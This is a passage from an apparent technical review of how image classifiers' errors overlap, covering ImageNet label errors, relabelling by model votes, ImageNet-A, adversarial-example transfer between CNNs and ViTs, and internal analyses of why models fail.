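These rates measure different things. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets; the true rate could be higher because people checked only the suspicious labels. Vasudevan and colleagues, who quote that paper's ImageNet figure, looked only at answers that seemed wrong, so their 44% is a share of those answers, not of all images.

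The newest audit is the most thorough. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a team of seven annotators draw a box around every object that a person would notice at first glance. The annotators studied related classes together before they labelled any images, and they could look at the predictions of models as hints. Of the 50,000 original labels, about 6,000 were wrong:

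- 5.5% of the images show one ImageNet class, but not the one in the label.
- 2.8% show several classes, and the label is none of them.
- 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all, so no answer can be right.

A third of the images show more than one class, though other estimates vary widely. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% using the labels from Beyer and colleagues, and about 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way. An earlier study of 1,000 images had found 30.0% and 34.4%. The estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but later excluded objects of a few dozen pixels that people could recognise only from context.

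### Networks repeat the wrong labels they learned

A wrong label can also make a mistaken answer count as correct. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, published an earlier stage of the same relabelling, which covers 625 of the 1,000 classes. In this set, 2,972 images have a wrong original label but do show at least one ImageNet class. From the published accuracies, one can calculate how often each model repeats the wrong label and how often it gives a correct one:

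| Model | Type and training | Repeats the wrong label | Gives a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Transformer, ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | CNN, ImageNet labels | 58% | 29% |
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN, ImageNet labels | 55% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 | Transformer, web images with text | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 38% | 38% |

The three networks trained on ImageNet labels repeat the wrong label on more than half of these images, whether they use convolution or attention. None of them trained on the validation images, but ImageNet's makers collected the training images the same way, so the two sets probably contain many of the same systematic mistakes. Researchers who compare models using the original labels miss the networks' shared mistakes, because κ, misclassification agreement and oracle accuracy all count them as correct.

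Beyer and colleagues found a related effect in pictures with several valid labels. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of the pictures in this class, but Noisy Student, a CNN, matched it on 71%. Nothing in the picture makes "desktop computer" more correct than "monitor", so the network must have learned which objects ImageNet tends to label. Models that have learned the same labelling pattern agree on the original label for a reason that has little to do with recognising objects.

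Corrected labels therefore help some models more than others. EVA-02 scored 90.1% with the original labels and 90.0% with the corrected ones, because it lost about as many correct answers as it gained. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. Volkov and colleagues later found the same pattern on the full validation set, where EVA-02 gained 0.05 percentage points and the newer GPT-5.4 gained 5.1.

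The relabelled set has its own weaknesses. The annotators were not experts on wildlife, so the 625 classes leave out many animals that are hard to tell apart. Seeing the models' predictions while labelling may also have biased the annotators towards those answers.

### When every model contradicts the label

Wrong labels can produce perfect agreement between models that make no mistakes. Suppose two classifiers always name the object correctly, and 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong. Both classifiers score 95% and are marked wrong on the same images, so κ is 1. They also give the same answer on each of those images, so their misclassification agreement is 1. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that the classifiers share a serious failure mode.

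Real test sets contain many such cases. Guo found that the share of wrong labels rises as more models fail, from 11.1% of all validation images to 28% of those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong and 61% of those that all 66 CNNs and ViTs get wrong. (Guo used the annotations from Volkov and colleagues but set aside uncertain cases, which explains the slightly lower overall rate.)

Most of the remaining 39% of these unanimous errors (26% of the total) are pictures with a correct label but several labelled objects, so a model could name a different one and still be right. Only 11% of the total, or 204 images, show a single, correctly labelled object and had none of the 66 models name a class present in the picture. These are the clearest cases of a shared failure to recognise an object.

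Guo's figures imply that all 66 models contradict the label on about 21% of the mislabelled images but on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A unanimous error is therefore a good reason to check the label. But a search for unanimous errors would miss almost four fifths of the wrong labels, partly because networks trained on ImageNet often predict the same wrong labels.

When a label is wrong, the models' answer can be wrong too. For 29% of the images that all 66 models get wrong, no model names a class that the annotators found in the picture. Some of these images show no ImageNet class, and on others both the label and the models are wrong.

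Wrong labels are also common among the hard images in other test sets. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that the same 66 models all get wrong are mislabeled. In ImageNet-Hard, a test set built from images that CLIP could not classify, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

Some images remain hard even when their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models get wrong and kept the 444 in which two separate relabellings found only the labelled class. The 36 models trained in other ways still got only 44% of these images right, double their score before the check.

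### Correcting labels by a vote among models

Models often agree with each other when a label is wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement alone is not enough to correct a label. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, and three networks classify the same 60 huskies as wolves because of the snow around them. If a vote among the networks replaces the labels, those 60 pictures are relabelled "wolf". Each network's measured accuracy rises by six percentage points although the network hasn't improved, and the accuracy of a better model that recognises the huskies falls by six. The shared mistake also disappears from every measure of error overlap that uses the new labels.

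Human review can have the same problem if model predictions determine which images people see. Beyer and colleagues used six models to propose labels. Where all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which reduced the number of images to review from 50,000 to 24,889. If models repeat more than half of the wrong labels, as in the later comparison, some of the labels kept this way will be wrong, although the researchers considered the step safe. Reviewers also saw only the classes suggested by the models or the original label, so they could not add a class that all of these had missed.

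Volkov and colleagues warn that judging labels by whether models agree can build the biases of current architectures into the test. They chose GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2 because the two models' errors were uncorrelated, but when both gave the same answer on an ImageNet picture, that answer was still wrong 4.7% of the time according to the new annotations. The original labels have a higher error rate, but the errors that come from relying on agreement would be ones that both models make.

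Asking models directly whether a label is wrong has similar limits. Guo used two vision-language models from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On images whose labels many classifiers fail to predict, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On random images, they found only 47% of the wrong labels. In a sample of the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, a person found 14 wrong labels, and the judges both rejected only one of those labels.

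Disagreement between models and annotators is more useful for choosing which images people should recheck than for correcting labels automatically. Kisel and colleagues gave their annotators difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label. The annotators saw both answers without knowing where they came from. They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and kept their label in the rest. Always accepting GPT-4o's answer would have corrected many mistakes and introduced about as many new ones.

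### 134 questions on which the models reject the answer key

The same uncertainty affects tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers tried to exclude any that a model can answer without the picture. The researchers looked for questions on which three models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano, agreed with one another but not with the answer key.

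They found 134 such questions, or 8.9%. On 117 of them, all three models chose the same option. On the other 17, the software could read only two of the models' answers, and those two agreed. These cases were most common in questions about fine visual detail (14.4%) and least common in mathematics and reasoning.

An earlier version of the software had found only 12 conflicts. It filled in some of the models' unreadable answers from the answer key, so the models seemed to agree with the key when they had not. Anyone who compares models needs to check how the software treats unreadable answers, because a small decision like this can hide most of the conflicts.

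The three models tend to make the same mistakes, so the 134 questions may not all be errors in the key. When two models were wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions lowered this to 26–27%. Two models guessing independently among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Misclassification agreement, with that third as the level expected by chance, is still between about 0.46 and 0.61.

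Some of this matching could come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both answer correctly would then be marked wrong for choosing the same option. The models' answers alone can't distinguish this from a shared mistake. Degtiarev and colleagues note that 8.9% is of the same order as the error rate an independent study of MMStar found with fresh human labels, but similar rates don't show that the two studies would flag the same questions. They therefore call the 134 questions candidates and publish the list with each model's answer so that people can check the pictures.

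## Images chosen or altered to fool one architecture

Most of the experiments so far gave several models the same images and compared their errors. Researchers can also start with images that one model gets wrong and check whether a model with a different architecture fails on them too. They find such images by searching ordinary photographs, or make them by changing a photograph's pixels very slightly. The two methods seem at first to give opposite results. Early ViTs misclassified most of the photographs in a set chosen because a CNN got them wrong, but small pixel changes that fool a CNN often leave a ViT's answer unchanged.

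### Photographs that defeat a ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the test set ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. They avoided classes that are easy to confuse, such as similar breeds of terrier, so that most mistakes would be serious ones. They then selected the images in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled or tagged.
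2. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, the researchers discarded the photograph.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, so that no single type of mistake would dominate.
4. They picked clear pictures of a single class by hand.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the second step, 1,452 the third and 80 the fourth. The finished set has 7,500 images, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

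Ordinary classifiers are usually right on at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures of these classes. On ImageNet-A, where random guessing would score 0.5%, they did far worse:

| Model | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CNN | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | CNN | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | CNN | 10.2% |
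| Res2Net-50 | CNN | 14.6% |
| DeiT-Small | ViT | 19.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | CNN | 22.4% |
| DeiT-Base | ViT | 28.2% |

The ResNet-50 in the table was trained separately from the one used for filtering, so the filter did not only select images that one training run happened to get wrong. DeiT-Small was more accurate than Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of weights, but DeiT-Small's training may explain the difference. It was trained partly on blends of two images, a technique called Mixup, which by itself raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 6.6%.

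After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring causes of failure:

- **Overly broad concepts:** networks took thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and confused tricycles with bicycles.
- **Colour and texture:** networks relied too heavily on them, for example in pictures of dragonflies.
- **Background:** networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.
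- **Unstable answers:** in different pictures of a swimming alligator, networks saw a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel.

These are examples and not counts, and they come from CNNs, so ViTs may fail on the same photographs for other reasons.

### ViTs, larger training sets and current models

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested ViTs and ResNets that had learned from three collections of very different sizes. All the models were finally trained on ImageNet-1K. Pairing models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy gives this comparison:

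| First training set | Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.3 million images) | ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 7.0% |
| | ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet-21K (12.8 million) | ViT-B/16 | 84.0% | 26.7% |
| | ResNet-50, three times as wide | 84.1% | 20.4% |
| JFT (300 million) | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| | ResNet-152, four times as wide | 87.3% | 51.2% |

The two architectures score almost the same in the first pair, the ViT scores higher in the second, and the ResNet scores higher in the third. Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead compared models of similar size and found that ViTs outperformed ResNets after training on JFT. Neither comparison is perfect, because equally accurate models can differ greatly in size. But the training data has a much larger effect than any of these gaps. The wide ResNet-152 scored 11.6% after training on ImageNet-1K alone, about 40 points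 lower than after training on JFT.

Other CNNs improved similarly. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A for the largest of a family of CNNs trained on Instagram pictures. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also found that giving modified ResNets larger input images significantly narrowed their gap to DeiT on ImageNet-A, perhaps because the objects in its photographs tend to be small.

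Recent models classify most ImageNet-A images correctly. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists scores between 69.3% and 87.3% for five large image encoders that were not trained on ImageNet's labels. Three of them scored higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, although choosing among ImageNet-A's 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. None of these studies tested a hybrid on ImageNet-A.

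### What selection by one model does to the scores

ImageNet-A puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage by design. Suppose two classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and 60 of these are errors for both. On a test made only of one classifier's errors, that classifier scores 0% and the other 40%. The two are equally accurate on the full set, so the gap comes entirely from whose errors were used to make the test. Selecting images that a mixed group of models all get wrong would not single out one design.

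The filter affected how later models scored. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models. Those less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with an improvement of at least 8% on ImageNet-A. Four other sets of natural photographs, collected without such a filter, showed no comparable change in trend. They conclude that this kind of filtering doesn't necessarily produce images that are hard for later models.

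A ViT that scores higher than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A correctly classifies some images that the ResNet gets wrong, but it need not have a different failure mode. It may also rely on backgrounds, but slightly less, and so get the milder cases right. A more accurate ResNet would do the same. To show a difference between architectures, researchers would need to also select photographs that a ViT misclassifies, then check whether ResNets of equal accuracy gain as much on that set as ViTs do on ImageNet-A.

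Low accuracy scores are more informative about shared errors. In the first pair above, the ViT is wrong on 93.0% of the images and the ResNet on 93.7%, so both must be wrong on at least 86.7%. In the third pair, both could be wrong on anywhere from 5% to 49% of the images. Accuracy alone therefore shows that the older models share many errors, but it is little help in judging the newer ones. Comparing errors image by image is more informative, and on ImageNet-A Xu and colleagues' κ values did not clearly separate CNN pairs from mixed pairs.

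### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration is usually so small that a person would still give the same answer as before. To find one, an attacker typically uses the model's weights to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the output. The attacker keeps the alteration small by limiting how much any pixel can change.

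An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it was not made for. To measure transfer from model A to model B, researchers take images that both classify correctly, alter them to fool A, and count how many B now gets wrong:

transfer rate = images that B gets wrong after the change / images that both got right before it

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured this for seven ImageNet models. Two were ordinary ResNets, two were BiT models (ResNets first trained on a larger collection), and three were ViTs. The researchers used 1,000 images for each pair, tried three methods of altering them and reported the highest rate. Pixels could move by about 16 of 255 brightness levels. These are the averages of the published rates, leaving out each model's effect on itself:

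| Changes made for | Fool ResNets | Fool BiT models | Fool ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 88% | 40% | 24% |
| BiT models | 18% | 26% | 10% |
| ViTs | 37% | 33% | 59% |

When the attacker had full access to a model, the strongest methods reduced the accuracy of every ViT and CNN to zero, so the ViTs were not harder to fool in general.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer between the three groups is generally low. But two of the groups are CNNs, and if we combine them, transfer from one CNN to another averages 38%, hardly more than the 35% from ViTs to CNNs. Only transfer from CNNs to ViTs, at 17%, is clearly lower. Changes made to fool a BiT model fooled ordinary ResNets less often than changes made to fool a ViT did, so a shared architecture doesn't guarantee high transfer.

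Image size also affects transfer rates. Transfer was about 90% between a ViT-B and a larger ViT-L that both take 224×224 images. It was 65% in one direction and 43% in the other between two versions of ViT-L with different image sizes, perhaps because resizing a picture disturbs a finely tuned pattern.

On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues also tested a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT. Image changes made to fool the hybrid also fooled the BiT models 60% of the time and the pure ViTs 50% of the time. Changes made for ViTs fooled the hybrid 29% of the time, while those made for CNNs fooled it less than 10% of the time. As a target, the hybrid therefore behaved more like a ViT, though this is evidence from only one model. Changes made for a network fooled a retrained copy of it between 86% and 100% of the time.

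### Sixty-nine models and newer measurements

Hwang and colleagues used transfer to measure how similar 69 ImageNet classifiers are. All had an accuracy of 79–83%, so unequal accuracy could not explain much of the result. For each pair, the researchers averaged the transfer rates in both directions, with a limit of eight brightness levels, and took the logarithm. They also retrained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT many times to see how much the training matters. Converted back from logarithms, the typical rates are roughly:

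| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method (such as image alterations or type of supervision) | 26% | 31% |

Across the 69 architectures, the typical rate was only about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes models more diverse than training does. For ordinary errors, the largest differences came instead from training on different data with a different objective. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the 69 architectures also differ in training, and Hwang and colleagues left out models that had used extra data.

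When they sorted the models into ten groups by transfer, ConvNeXt ended up with Swin and other models that first cut the image into 4×4 patches, not with the ResNets. Seven of the eight models they class as hybrids fell into two groups made up mostly of transformers and hybrids. The first layer therefore seems to matter, as does the choice between convolution and attention.

Newer measurements confirm that transfer is often high within a family and lower from CNNs to ViTs:

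- *NAT* (2025) made changes using VGG-16, a CNN. With one attempt per image, they fooled an average of 84.0% across 16 architectures but only 25.0% across seven transformers. With 40 attempts, the rate for transformers rose to 53.5%.
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical images and found transfer of 91.1–93.4% among ViTs and 72–82.4% among CNNs.
- *Defense That Attacks* (2025) measured transfer within and between the two families. In all four directions, changes transferred better if the model they were made for had itself trained on adversarial examples.

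Attack success rates depend on the attack method as well as the models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that tests many methods, found that an attack's success against ordinary models does not always predict its success against defended ones.

### Why natural errors can be shared when small changes are not

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran both tests on the same families of ViTs and ResNets, so differences between the models in different studies can't explain the conflict. The ViTs failed on ImageNet-A much as the ResNets did. Yet image changes made for a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and those made for a ResNet lowered a ViT's accuracy even less. On the models they were made for, the same changes reduced accuracy to between 2% and 25%. The study did not test transfer between two ViTs or two ResNets, so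 its results don't establish how much of the failure to transfer is due to architecture.

These changes moved each pixel by only one brightness level, about a sixteenth of the limit that Mahmood and colleagues used. A simplified example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose each model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and the two models' weights differ only in sign. Every pixel is then shifted by one level in whichever direction lowers the first model's score. If the second model's weights have the same sign for 60% of the pixels, then 60% of the shifts lower its score and 40% raise it. Its score falls only a fifth as much as the first model's, so the shifts would have to be five times larger to lower it by the same amount. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example fits the measurements, in which changes of one level hardly transfer between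 the architectures and changes of sixteen levels transfer fairly often.

A natural photograph is not tuned to any model's weights. One with a tiny object or a misleading background differs from a typical training picture by far more than one brightness level per pixel, and the difference affects cues that many networks have learned to use. ImageNet-A thus tests whether models struggle with the same unusual scenes, while transfer tests whether they are sensitive to the same small changes to an ordinary picture. Models can share one weakness without sharing the other. Across all 2,346 pairs of Hwang and colleagues' models, the correlation between transfer and the benefit of combining the two models was −0.32. Pairs with low transfer tended to make better ensembles, but transfer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that benefit.

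CNNs and ViTs may also respond to different kinds of detail. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs rely less on fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, which would explain why changes made to fool CNNs often fail to fool them. *Season* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that shape-based and texture-based features conflict. Its method handles coarse structure and fine texture separately, and it improved the transfer of eight existing methods to CNNs, ViTs and other networks. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method also changes which parts of the picture it targets. Fine detail may not be the full explanation, since the similarities between models stayed much the same when Hwang and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with changes restricted to coarse patterns.

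The two architectures can share weaknesses even when transfer between them is low, because most changes are calculated to fool one model without regard to the other. Mahmood and colleagues therefore calculated changes for a ViT and a BiT model together. On ImageNet, these changes succeeded 91.8% of the time against an ensemble that picks one of the two models at random for each image. An average that high means that at least about 84% of the altered images fooled both models. Changes that fool both architectures are evidently common, even though a search aimed at one model often misses them.

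The same ensemble did much better against an attacker who could see only its answers. Accuracy under one such attack rose by 32 percentage points on ImageNet and by 73 on CIFAR-100. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the gain to the low transfer between the two architectures. Part of it may instead come from the random choice of model, because an attacker who learns from repeated answers gets less reliable information when those answers come from different models.

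## Whether the same error has the same cause inside the network

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose a picture shows a teapot on a beach, and two models both answer "seashore". Each model divides the picture into 100 patches, scores every patch for both classes and averages the scores. The teapot covers 20 patches. The first model gives those patches a score of 0 for "teapot", so it has missed the object. The second model gives each of them 10 for "teapot" and gives each of the 80 beach patches 4 for "seashore". Its average is 2 for "teapot" and 3.2 for "seashore", so it answers "seashore" even though it detected the teapot.

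Error consistency (κ) and misclassification agreement count these two errors as the same, although the errors have different remedies. The first model has to get better at recognising teapots, while the second has to get better at combining evidence it already has.

### Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) looked for both kinds of failure. They cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet validation photographs and used image-editing software to remove the main object from 1,137 photographs, leaving only the background. They then pasted objects onto 260 of these backgrounds to make 953,862 pictures.

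To measure how poorly an object fits a background, they used the final layers of ten classifiers, five CNNs and five ViTs. The final layer holds one list of weights, u, for each class, and the distance between classes i and j is

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

The distance is small if a classifier uses similar features to recognize both classes. The researchers put the distances on a common scale and averaged them over the ten classifiers. Then, for each background, they ranked the classes by their distance from the class of the object originally there.

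All 35 models they tested, including CNNs, transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, or 14.5 on average, from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest. The average fall was still 9.9 points after the researchers adjusted for the objects' size and position and for the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs. However, accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, more often in human settings than in nature.

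The models clearly use information in the background. With the object removed, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, but Bersch and colleagues did not compare the errors picture by picture, so this doesn't show that the models fail on the same pictures.

### Reading an answer from every patch

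Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16, which normally makes its prediction from the class token, an extra item in the sequence. They also applied the network's final layer to each of the 196 patches, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a predicted class for each patch, chosen from the 1,000 classes.

They did this for 75,000 of the pictures and sorted the errors into two types:

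- **No detection:** fewer than 20 patches name the object's class.
- **Found but lost:** at least 20 patches name it, but the final answer is wrong.

In the clearest correct answers, the number of patches labeled with the object's name grew from about 2 to 142 as the picture passed through the network. It reached only about 54 in found-but-lost errors and about 3.5 in no-detection errors.

The correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of found-but-lost errors, typically in second place. It was in the top five in 37% of no-detection errors and typically ranked ninth. In the found-but-lost cases, the class token moved closer to the object's class until the last layer and then moved away from it, even though the evidence in the patches continued to strengthen.

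The researchers then tested whether the lost evidence was still usable. They replaced the model's first answer with its second when the two scores were close, the classes were dissimilar and the patches supporting the second answer formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same pictures they tested the method on. They also note that the experiment doesn't establish what causes these errors.

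Most of the extra errors on poorly matching backgrounds were no-detection errors, while the share of found-but-lost errors changed less. An unfamiliar background therefore seems to hurt ViT-B/16 mainly by keeping the object's class from appearing in the patches. The phrase "reliance on the background" can describe either type of error.

### Two routes to an error in five transformers

Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more transformers. The last two columns below follow from their published accuracies and found-but-lost rates.

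| Model | Correct | Found but lost | No detection | Share of errors found but lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 48.0% | 11% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 28.7% | 33% |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 20% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 17% |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | 31% |

The mix varies widely even within this one family. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are almost equally accurate, but a third of ViT-B/16's errors are found but lost, compared with a fifth of ViT-L/16's. DeiT-B/16 has essentially the same design as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently, and its share is about half as large. ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no class token and averages its patches instead, as in the teapot example. It has the highest found-but-lost rate of the five, so this kind of failure doesn't require a class token.

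The study doesn't report how often two models get the same picture wrong for different internal reasons, but the table suggests that it happens. ViT-S/16 gets 53.7% of the pictures wrong. If it gets the same share of ViT-B/16's found-but-lost pictures wrong, those joint errors make up about 7.6% of the set. Only 5.7% of the set is found but lost for ViT-S/16, so on at least 1.9% of the pictures, or about 1,400, ViT-B/16 would detect the object and lose it while ViT-S/16 would not detect it. The real number is probably larger, since models usually share more errors than expected by chance.

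The two categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. In the four models with a class token, the final layer was trained on that token and not on the patches, so a patch may contain information about the object that the layer cannot use. The average object covers about 10% of the picture, or roughly 20 patches. If a network recognised a smaller object only in the patches it occupies, the threshold would make the error count as no detection. Attention also mixes information between patches, so a patch classified as the object doesn't have to lie on it.

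Nobody has yet done this analysis on the CNNs in the study. It should be possible for a ResNet, which averages a final map of 7×7 cells and then applies one layer of weights. Applying the weights to each cell before averaging gives the same scores. The results would be harder to interpret, though. Raghu and colleagues found that a ViT patch's final features corresponded most closely to its own part of the picture, whereas a ResNet cell's features corresponded about equally to a broad area. A high teapot score in a ResNet cell would therefore be weaker evidence of where the network detected the teapot.

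### Shared features and shared errors

Other researchers have compared the features inside networks without sorting errors by cause. If two networks contain the same features, a misleading feature could cause the same error in both. Their methods differ in how precisely they identify a shared feature.

CKA, the score that Raghu and colleagues used, compares whole layers. For each layer, it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of images, and then measures how well the two tables match:

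CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)]

K and L are the two tables. HSIC centres them, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the layers arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. Raghu and colleagues also found that a ViT's layers resemble one another throughout the network, while a ResNet's layers fall into distinct stages. Large ViTs learned to use short-range attention in their early layers when trained on about 300 million images, but not when trained only on ImageNet-1K.

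CKA summarises a whole set of images in one number, so it can't identify the feature behind a particular error. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for matches between individual units. Each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in an image, and the method correlates these maps across 1,600 generated images. It keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five best matches. The networks included ResNet-50s, ViTs and image generators, trained with labels, with captions or without either. The researchers typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, such as a dog's nose, the outline of an object or the colour red.

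One example comes close to a shared internal error. In a picture of a dog whose tongue isn't visible, a ResNet-50 and an image generator both responded where the tongue would normally be. The researchers mention this as a risk of their method, which can match units that respond to a feature's usual surroundings rather than to the feature itself. But this is only one example, and neither network was labeling the picture. The researchers also edited pictures by changing the shared units in the generators, for instance to remove the beer from a glass. These edits show that the units affect what a generator draws, but they don't show whether the units affect a classifier's errors.

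The method did not work on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched units between diffusion transformers and CLIP ViTs at four sizes, again by comparing what they respond to.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to match units between networks. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a common dictionary of 6,144 concepts for three transformers: an ordinary ViT, SigLIP (trained on images with text) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). An encoder converts one model's activations into a few active concepts, and three decoders use those concepts to reconstruct the activations of all three models. The training error is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, which favours concepts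 that are useful for every model.

About 100 of the most important concepts were active in all three models 50–80% of the times they were active in one. Others were active mainly in one model, such as the concepts for converging lines and depth in DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that the more often a concept was active in all three models, the more important it tended to be (r = 0.63). Part of this correlation is built into the measures. They defined importance as a concept's average contribution to the reconstruction, and a concept that is active more often tends to contribute more and has more chances to be active in all three models at once.

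None of these three methods links common features to common errors. A feature can matter for reconstructing activations without affecting the final answer, and the dictionary covers no CNNs. To test for a link, researchers could take images that two models both get wrong, suppress one shared feature in each model and check whether both answers become correct. If only one answer changed, the feature would not explain the shared error. Similar representations alone are weak evidence of a shared cause, as the comparisons of training objectives showed.

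### Removing a cue from the picture

Researchers can test what causes an error without examining the network's internals by removing a cue from the image and measuring how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to retest the claim that CNNs rely on texture while people rely on shape.

That claim rests largely on cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues identify three problems with them. The added texture often contains pieces of shape and colour. It also covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the competing shape. People in the original experiments answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Earlier comparisons of shape bias in CNNs and ViTs used the same kind of image, so at least the first two problems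 affect them too.

The new test uses 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. The researchers cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6×6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduces texture while keeping most edges, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. The table shows what share of their original accuracy 20 people and several models kept on the altered pictures.

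| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

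The ResNet with basic training depended much more on local shape than on texture. With modern training, it kept more than twice as much accuracy on finely shuffled pictures, almost as much as the ViT. But EfficientNet, another CNN with modern training, kept only 24%.

The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on different kinds of images, the networks relied most on shape in everyday photographs, but more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. A cue that causes errors in one field may therefore matter little in another, even if the architecture is the same.

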